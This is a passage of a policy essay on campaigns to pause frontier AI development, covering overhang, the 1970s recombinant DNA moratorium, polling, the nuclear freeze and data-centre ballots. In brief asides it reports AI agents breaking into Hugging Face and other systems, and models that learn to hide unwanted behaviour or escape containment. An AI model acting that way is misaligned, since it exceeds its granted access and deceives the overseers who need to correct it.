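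The Ban Act might hinder this research. The Standard reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, and alignment researchers do it constantly, for example to find out whether they have removed an unwanted behavior or only taught the model to hide it. Unless the bill makes an exception for them, they could not run such experiments on any model above 10²⁵ operations, and those are the models they most need to understand. They could still observe these models and experiment on smaller ones, but a remedy that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

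A central research body would also need funding. Elmore asks whether there should be one, like the IAEA or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but does not say who would fund it. Sanders and Casar mention no money for research in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. CERN's member states contribute roughly in proportion to national income, and governments could finance an AI laboratory the same way.

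The cost looks manageable. At $40,000 each, 10,000 H100 chips would cost $400 million, or $100 million a year over four years. Buildings and electricity might double that to $200 million a year. If the laboratory also hired 1,000 researchers, a fifth of the number at the leading AI companies, and paid them $500,000 each, salaries would add $500 million a year. The total would be about $700 million a year, roughly half of CERN's budget. The laboratory could not compete in training frontier models, but the pause would forbid such training.

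Governments could instead charge AI companies for the research, since the companies would still be earning money from their existing models. American drug companies pay fees that cover much of the cost of reviewing new medicines. The fees have sped up reviews, but critics complain that they make the regulator dependent on the industry. AI companies that paid for the research would have a similar influence over the people deciding when development could resume, a decision in which the companies have an obvious interest.

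### The overhang objection

A pause could also make the restart more dangerous. With frontier training paused, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods. When the pause ended, companies could use all of this at once, and AI might improve suddenly instead of step by step. People in the field call this stored-up potential an overhang.

Its size depends on what the pause covers. If a company's computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, it would grow 2⁴ = 16 times during a two-year pause. Better methods, improving at the same rate as before, would make each operation 3² = 9 times as useful. The company's first training run afterwards could be worth

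16 × 9 = 144

times its last run before the pause. If governments stopped companies from adding chips, the factor would be 9. If they also managed to stop research into better methods, it would be close to 1.

The leap requires more than a large increase in training compute. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that the limit would have to end suddenly, or companies would have to find a way round it, and they would then have to catch up with where they would have been without a pause. They would probably not catch up fully, because companies learn from each training run how to do the next. A run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if they had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A pause would also deprive them of the revenue, investment and better AI tools that each new generation of models brings.

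AI may still be unusually prone to overhang. A commenter on another AI Impacts post pointed out that progress in many technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, so a halt leaves little room for a sudden catch-up afterward. With AI, the main constraint may be computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models.

If companies stopped building data centres during the pause, the time needed to build new ones would limit the leap. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two years for a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, and four to five for Meta's larger Hyperion site. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. But Finke cites newer Epoch AI data in which the fastest company finished a frontier data centre in about four months. Companies would also have a reason to keep building, since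 they would need more chips to serve customers. Sanders's data centre moratorium would remove that source of overhang, so it would complement his other bill.

The simplest approach is to lift the limit gradually. AI Impacts recommends planning from the start for what comes after a ceiling, preferably audits of training runs or a ceiling that rises slowly. A slow rise would bring stockpiled chips into use a few at a time, but it would not hold back better methods in the same way. After two years, a training run at the old limit could achieve what would have taken nine times as much computing power before the pause. Officials who wanted to restart from the old level of ability would therefore have to set the first limit at a ninth of the old one, and companies that had waited two years would object. PauseAI's long-term plan would address the problem earlier, by restricting the publication of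 more efficient methods and, if necessary, improvements in hardware.

This objection applies more to the conditional pause than to the Ban Act. Under the Ban Act, companies would still need a charter and approval when the pause ended, so officials could prevent a rush. The conditional pause has no such protection. If one company resumed training, its rivals could resume the same day. Each would have two years of new chips and a strong fear of falling behind.

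It is less clear how much harm a leap would do. Even if companies caught up completely, AI would be about as capable as it would have been without the pause, and researchers would have had two more years to work on safety. But they couldn't have studied the models in between, and AI Impacts suggests that research may be most useful when models are close to becoming dangerous. Society would also have less time to adjust to each improvement. If today's models are good enough to learn from, the two extra years would probably help researchers more than studying the intermediate models would have.

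Some opponents use overhang as a reason not to pause now. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a rebuttal, summarises the argument of one critic, Leicht, who thinks AI development is going fairly well because there is little overhang at present and democracies control the chip supply chain. Leicht fears that a pause would worsen these conditions. That is a reasonable objection to a badly designed pause, but it assumes that any pause would increase overhang, when a pause that also covered new chips would keep it low.

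### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The moratorium that the Future of Life Institute's staff cited in 2023 led to lasting rules. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

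In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", asking scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also urged caution with other animal DNA, but most of biology could carry on as usual.

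Berg's group proposed in a short letter that the pause last until scientists understood the hazards better or had adequate means of stopping the new molecules from spreading. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

The NIH set up its committee that October. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast. They still did not know how dangerous the experiments were, and some thought the danger was imaginary. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Researchers could do the safest experiments with ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The moratorium ended for most of the work after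 seven months, but the participants continued to rule out a few experiments, including those with the most dangerous pathogens.

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary bench to a laboratory behind airlocks, and three of biological containment. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had spent about a year developing a strain of *E. coli* that could hardly live outside a laboratory. Universities had to set up committees to check compliance, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grant. As experience reassured biologists, the NIH began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s.

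The scientists ended their pause by finding a way to contain whatever they made, which their exit condition allowed as an alternative to proof of safety. They could not have proved safety in 1975. Microbiologists could adapt their long experience of handling dangerous germs. AI developers have much less to build on, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and the people who most want a pause worry about models that would be far better at escaping.

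The NIH could regulate most of the scientists without a new law because they worked at universities and depended on public grants. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, but hardly any were doing such work in 1974. Genentech, the first prominent company to use the new methods, was only a few months old when the NIH published the guidelines. Frontier AI developers are private companies with enormous investments to recover. A government that wanted the same power over them would have to pass a law or control their supply of chips.

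The public had little part in the decision at Asilomar, which soon caused trouble. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory, halted the riskier experiments in the city for three months, and later extended the halt. A board of residents, none of them specialists in the field, questioned scientists for months before recommending that the work go ahead with extra safeguards. The council agreed in early 1977. This process is close to what Pull the Plug wants, and it worked in well under a year. But the residents had federal guidelines to start from, and the council could inspect every laboratory affected by its decision.

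The scientists behind the moratorium could also trust their colleagues abroad, at least those doing open research. They did not know that the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that would use the new genetic methods to develop biological weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and, as Finke notes, Boris Yeltsin later admitted that it had violated the treaty. The Americans had ended their own biological weapons programme in 1969 and did not need to match the Soviet one. If a government secretly continued frontier AI research during a pause, its rivals might not be able to ignore what it had built.

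## Have the protests moved companies or governments?

No frontier developer has stopped all its training since the protests began, and no government has ordered a pause. Campaigners claim some smaller successes, and PauseAI has a theory about what is still needed.

### Legislators who agree in private

In their essay, da Rui and Fournes imagine a policy expert who briefs a member of the European Parliament on the dangers of AI. The briefing convinces the member, but she does nothing because acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting, and none of her voters has written to her about it. If letters had been arriving for six months, the same briefing might have led her to act. They say Saskia Bricmont's request for more public support showed them the same problem in real life.

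One remark at a friendly conference is thin evidence, since a politician who asks for more public support may be declining politely. The general idea is sensible, though, and the essay builds on it. A pause has to be an international agreement, in PauseAI's view, and needs five conditions:

1. The public visibly wants a pause, so leaders gain by signing.
2. Enough experts and other influential people agree that pausing is the responsible course.
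3. Several major powers want an agreement enough to make staying out unattractive.
4. The technical and legal plans are ready.
5. Somebody can turn a sudden event into political action before attention moves on.

PauseAI says it can supply conditions 1, 3 and 5, and leaves the other two mostly to experts and policy organisations. Its claim to condition 3 is the weakest, because China would have to agree and PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia. The essay also concedes that governments agreed earlier moratoriums, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong movement behind them. It answers that companies and governments have far more to gain from AI. That is a good reason to think a pause needs a movement, but it doesn't show that a movement would be enough.

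The sociologist Charles Tilly thought political leaders notice a movement for its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. PauseAI tries to show these through emails as well as marches. Its first campaign across national groups produced thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries, or a few hundred per country on average. PauseAI's British organisers want 20 volunteers in every constituency, ready to write to their MP and attend a meeting. That would take 13,000 people across 650 constituencies, far fewer than the million they dream of bringing to Westminster.

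### Is attendance doubling?

In the first half of 2026, the British organisers estimated that attendance at their protests was doubling roughly every seven months. PauseAI's two London marches that year were about 8.7 months apart. Starting from 300 people in February, the estimate predicts

300 × 2^(8.7/7) ≈ 710

people in November. If ETV Bharat's figure of roughly 1,000 is right, attendance doubled in about five months. If the "hundreds" in Yeni Şafak means 400, doubling would take 21 months. The counts are compatible with the claim, but they are also compatible with much faster or slower growth.

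They may understate how fast PauseAI is growing. According to the organisers, Pull the Plug brought half of the February crowd, whereas PauseAI UK organised the November march by itself. But even if 1,000 people came in November and attendance kept doubling every seven months, the first march of a million people would not come until autumn 2032.

The growth may owe more to news about AI than to the organisers. Between the two marches, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and several chief executives called for a slower pace. The British organisers themselves expect most of their recruits to join because of progress in AI. But San Francisco's crowds shrank between July and October despite the same news, so London's organisers probably deserve some of the credit.

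### What people tell pollsters

Americans already favoured a pause before the larger marches. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports 67% support in the summer of 2025, when a PauseAI protest in London drew a few dozen people. The table compares this with three polls from September 2026, reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

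| Pollster and source | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, in Verasight | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against, 17% unsure |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | More than 1,300 likely US voters, September 2026 | The Sanders and Casar plan: a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
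| Public First, in The Blaze | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times | US adults, late September 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Support for a pause was 20 points lower in the Public First poll than in the Data for Progress poll, although they came out only about a week apart. Public First made people choose between lower risk and further benefits. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes the options as pausing because AI is good enough now, or continuing to develop it for "significant benefits". Data for Progress asked about a plan that included a regulator and a ban, without making respondents weigh it against anything.

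Undecided people explain part of the difference. Without them, support is 73% in the Data for Progress poll and 61% in the Public First poll. The remaining 12-point gap must come from the wording, the bill's other provisions and the difference between likely voters and all adults.

The word "pause" may also suggest something milder than campaigners intend. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people wanted AI slowed down, but very few wanted it stopped completely. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Someone could hold these views and still have backed the Sanders and Casar pause.

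Estimates of how many people fear extinction vary in the same way. In the Public First poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 37% thought the risk was significant or worse. In an Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Most of the difference between 63% and 33% therefore comes from counting people who chose "moderate".

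Advocates prefer the higher poll numbers. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites an October 2025 Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of respondents wanted an "immediate pause" until developers had proved advanced AI safe.

Public First asked the same questions in six countries, and support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24. Britain has had the largest marches, but support there is only three points higher than in the United States. The protests do not seem to have changed many minds, although PauseAI could reply that it is trying to organise people who already agree.

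Voters can easily agree that AI should be regulated, so legislators want to know whether the issue will decide votes. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reported for Fox News that nearly eight in ten registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. But Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that only 44% of respondents called AI very important to their vote. It ranked eleventh of sixteen issues, just behind abortion and guns. The figure was 54% among supporters of Democratic candidates and 34% among supporters of Republican candidates.

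The figure is higher in an NBC exit poll reported in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, where 56% of voters said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so data centres may account for much of that figure. Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support building them nearby. These polls give members of Congress good reason to oppose a local data centre and some reason to support regulation, but less reason to fear losing their seats over a pause.

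### The nuclear freeze

The movement against nuclear weapons got much further with voters. According to The Nation, the activist Randy Kehler and others put a nuclear freeze on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts in 1980. It won 59% of the vote in districts that Reagan carried. In November 1982, nine states held referendums on a freeze, and voters approved it in all but Arizona. Altogether, the freeze votes covered about a third of the American electorate.

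Randall Forsberg thought most people avoided campaigns that involved technical arguments or asked their own country to disarm alone, so she designed a simple demand for a nuclear freeze that applied to both superpowers. At least 70% of Americans supported it in polls. PauseAI's demand for a treaty follows the same reasoning.

Congress gave the nuclear freeze movement little. The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, two months after the march to Central Park. It passed a symbolic one in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149. Later that month, it released money for a new long-range missile, the MX. The Senate set the freeze aside in October.

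Reagan told nuclear freeze protesters in a radio address in April 1982 that he was with them, and in May he proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons. Later that year he began to describe the movement as a Soviet plot, a claim for which the FBI and CIA found no evidence. His communications director said many people saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the president's plans for defence. His national security adviser wanted to keep secret that the administration was paying attention to the activists.

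In 1984 every major Democratic candidate for president endorsed a freeze, and Reagan beat the nominee, Walter Mondale, in 49 states. Kehler later regretted allying with politicians who had joined only because they disliked Reagan. AI campaigners run a similar risk with Sanders and Casar, whose plan has the support of few Republican politicians, although 63% of Republicans supported it in the Data for Progress poll.

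Reagan then moved towards arms control himself. He nearly agreed with Gorbachev in 1986 to begin abolishing nuclear weapons, and signed a treaty on medium-range missiles in 1987. Both countries eventually cut their arsenals by more than 80%, which a freeze would not have done.

Historians disagree about why. Henry Maar, whose book *Freeze!* is The Nation's main source, gives both leaders credit but says public demand and antinuclear activism made the peace possible. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a long history of the movement, also thinks protest was decisive. Beth Fischer dates Reagan's change to January 1984, before Gorbachev took power, and stresses Reagan's fright over a NATO exercise that Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for war. Paul Lettow argues Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the marches. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who accepted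 terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

The officials' private worries are the best evidence of the movement's influence. They make it likely that the protests led Reagan to offer talks sooner, but the 1982 talks achieved nothing, and the treaty also depended on a new Soviet leader.

Marching may not have been the nuclear freeze movement's most effective activity. In December 1983, 24% of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was the country's most important problem. That was nearly four times the share in July, which implies that only 6 or 7% had given that answer a year after a million people marched in New York. Between the two surveys, some 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack. A freeze activist had run its publicity campaign, and Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him "greatly depressed".

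The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Governments owned the warheads, so a president could stop building them without taking a product away from anyone, whereas half of the Americans in the Ipsos poll said that AI was good for them personally. The public knew what had happened to Hiroshima, while the worst danger from AI is still a forecast. The freeze would have preserved a rough balance between two superpowers, but a pause would keep China in second place.

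The freeze campaign also had more time. Seven years passed between Forsberg's proposal and the 1987 treaty. Seven years after the 2023 open letter would be 2030, three years after the AI Futures Project now expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers.

### What researchers know about protest

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because people tend to turn out where opinion is already moving. In 2013, Andreas Madestam and three other economists addressed this problem by using rainfall on 15 April 2009, when hundreds of thousands of Americans attended Tea Party rallies against taxes and government spending. Fewer people attended where it rained. In districts that stayed dry, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 election, and representatives voted more conservatively afterwards. This supports PauseAI's view that visible supporters can change what a legislator does, although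 the Tea Party had a major party ready to adopt its demands.

The research that da Rui and Fournes cite is mostly about recruitment. Doug McAdam studied people who had applied to spend the summer of 1964 registering black voters in Mississippi. All of them believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were going and experience of organising. Damon Centola found that people adopt costly or controversial behaviour after repeated contact with several people they trust, so a broadcast is rarely enough. PauseAI therefore trains volunteers who recruit and train others. These findings help with building a movement, but they do not show whether a government will listen to it.

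Disruptive protests can reduce support for the groups that stage them, but may help more moderate groups. In experiments published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg and two colleagues found that people supported a movement less after reading about extreme actions such as blocking a highway, because they identified less with the activists. After the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022, researchers found that people who had become more aware of the group also felt more sympathy for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. If AI protests work the same way, Stop AI's blockades could reduce its own support while increasing support for PauseAI.

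Violence is riskier for everyone. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied black-led protests in the 1960s and found that white voters near peaceful protests moved towards the Democrats, while violent protests moved voters towards the Republicans, perhaps by enough to decide the 1968 election. PauseAI's leaders fear the same reaction. They include an association with violence in their list of ways the movement could fail, and call it catastrophic unless they respond fast.

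The campaign against genetically modified crops in Europe shows that protest can help stop a commercial technology. Activists tore up test fields and picketed supermarkets in the late 1990s, when a scandal over infected beef had already made Europeans distrust official assurances about food. British supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own brands. In 1999 several governments said they would block new approvals, and the European Union approved no new modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004. In 2000 an English jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace volunteers of criminal damage for destroying a field of modified maize, whereas the jury in Wynd Kaufmyn's case did not acquit.

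The sociologist Rachel Schurman attributes much of this success to the industry's structure. Supermarkets competed for worried customers and could replace the ingredients cheaply, so activists did not have to persuade the seed companies. AI has no obvious equivalent of the supermarkets. Employers and software companies buy AI because they want what it does, and their customers often like it. The European halt also had gaps, since American farmers kept planting modified crops and Europe kept importing modified soya for animal feed. A pause in AI development with similar gaps would not satisfy anyone who fears superintelligence.

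### Data centres on the ballot

Opponents of data centres have achieved more than the campaigners for a pause. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures and chose new limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers counted up to 47 measures. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens initiated more than half of the measures, and cites an activist group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the approval of large industrial projects.

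The margins were wide, but few people voted. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, count 265,967 votes, 77% of them for restrictions. More than 100 million Americans voted in each of the two previous midterms, so these votes equal about a quarter of one per cent of normal midterm turnout. The freeze ballots of the 1980s covered a third of the electorate.

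Many of the measures are also modest. Several apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, or last only 180 days. National Law Review warns developers about the new rules but adds that existing sites face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. A company that already has data centres could therefore gain from a vote against building more.

Candidates who opposed data centres did well too. Slade and colleagues found at least 47 winners of congressional races who had supported a federal moratorium, including 17 who took seats from Republicans. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won by about five points. But Democrats did well overall that day, and the advocacy group behind the count does not say how many moratorium supporters lost. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Keith Durkin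 of Ohio Northern University cautioned against reading too much into the results, although his institute had found that 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities.

These voters are potential allies for the pause campaigns, but few of them seem to be voting against AI. In a poll described by RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 18% cited water as their main concern about data centres, 18% cited energy, and only 14% cited a negative view of AI itself. In Howell Township, Michigan, more than 100 people spoke against a project at a meeting that ran past 2 a.m., and almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. Understanding AI, which describes the meeting, points out that some AI safety advocates think the water problem is greatly exaggerated, and that residents may lose interest in AI once they have stopped the local project.

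The allies have also backed opposing candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political fund led by Brad Carson, an AI safety advocate, backed Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. The same division exists within PauseAI. In a comment on the essay by da Rui and Fournes, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The group still focuses on extinction when it addresses politicians.

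The London marches show limited agreement on a pause. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who came in February because of present harms ended the day in favour of one, but those people had chosen to march with PauseAI. Pull the Plug's march in December had a different demand. A News reports that Amnesty International and the Good Law Project supported the December march, along with campaigners against particular data centres who had travelled from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff.

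A coalition this broad can agree to oppose the AI companies and perhaps support a moratorium on new data centres, which would give residents what they want and slow the growth of training compute. It is less likely to stay united in support of a treaty on training runs. If residents won local vetoes and lower bills, many would have no reason to keep protesting. The nuclear freeze movement had less trouble staying united because its members, from bishops to retired admirals, feared the same weapons.

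### What changed after the protests

The table lists events that campaigners might count as progress.

| What happened | What came shortly before | How much the protesters can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind let the British government's AI institute test Gemini 3 Pro before release | A PauseAI UK letter, signed by 60 politicians, over DeepMind's safety commitments; the institute had not had early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Possibly a good deal |
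| Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would advocate a joint pause | The hunger strike outside his office four months earlier | Possibly a little |
| About 40 towns restricted data centres | Petitions and local campaigns | Nearly all of it, but the credit belongs to residents |
| Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026 | Coxon's resignation and several break-ins by AI agents | Little |
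| Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, joined the calls for a pause | The developers' own warnings | Little |
| OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns, after months of incidents | Little |
| Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for urgent regulation | A cyberattack with AI on the Department for Work and Pensions | Little |

The letter to DeepMind is the campaigners' best example of influence. They named one broken promise, and the company changed its behaviour on that point a couple of months later. DeepMind may have planned the change anyway, but the timing and the close match to the complaint make some influence plausible. But this was a letter from politicians rather than a march, and it did not ask for a pause.

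Michaël Trazzi considers his hunger strike a success because of Hassabis's answer at Davos. Hassabis was replying to a journalist, and there is no record of what he would have said the year before. Two months later, Sanders cited Hassabis in the findings of his Senate data centre bill as a supporter of a pause or slowdown. If the strike led to the journalist's question, the two people protesting outside an office helped to get that citation into the bill, which did not get past committee.

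For the later events, causes other than the protests are easier to identify. According to Digi24, von der Leyen argued that if the executives and researchers developing the technology were clear about the danger, Europe should be too. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, says OpenAI cancelled its release over safety. Trazzi's marches were meant to persuade company staff, but the July staff statement followed the Hugging Face break-in and did not ask for a pause.

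The protesters' direct demands have mostly failed. Anthropic did not restore its promise to pause after they marched to its offices in March, and Amodei has since called a pause undesirable. Trump still rejects a pause, even though 67% of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

PauseAI could reply that it is preparing for a crisis, its fifth condition. Da Rui and Fournes borrow the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler to describe a sudden surge of protest that a movement can use only if it has organised beforehand. September 2026 looked like the start of one. Coxon's warning reached an enormous audience, but only a few dozen people marched in San Francisco nine days later.

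The group's explanation is a lack of money. It had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and in the summer of 2026 it expected its funds to run out in October. Fournes is more than 80% confident that with ten times the resources the group could build a large and effective movement in under two years. Even if the money had arrived that summer, the two years would have run until the summer of 2028.
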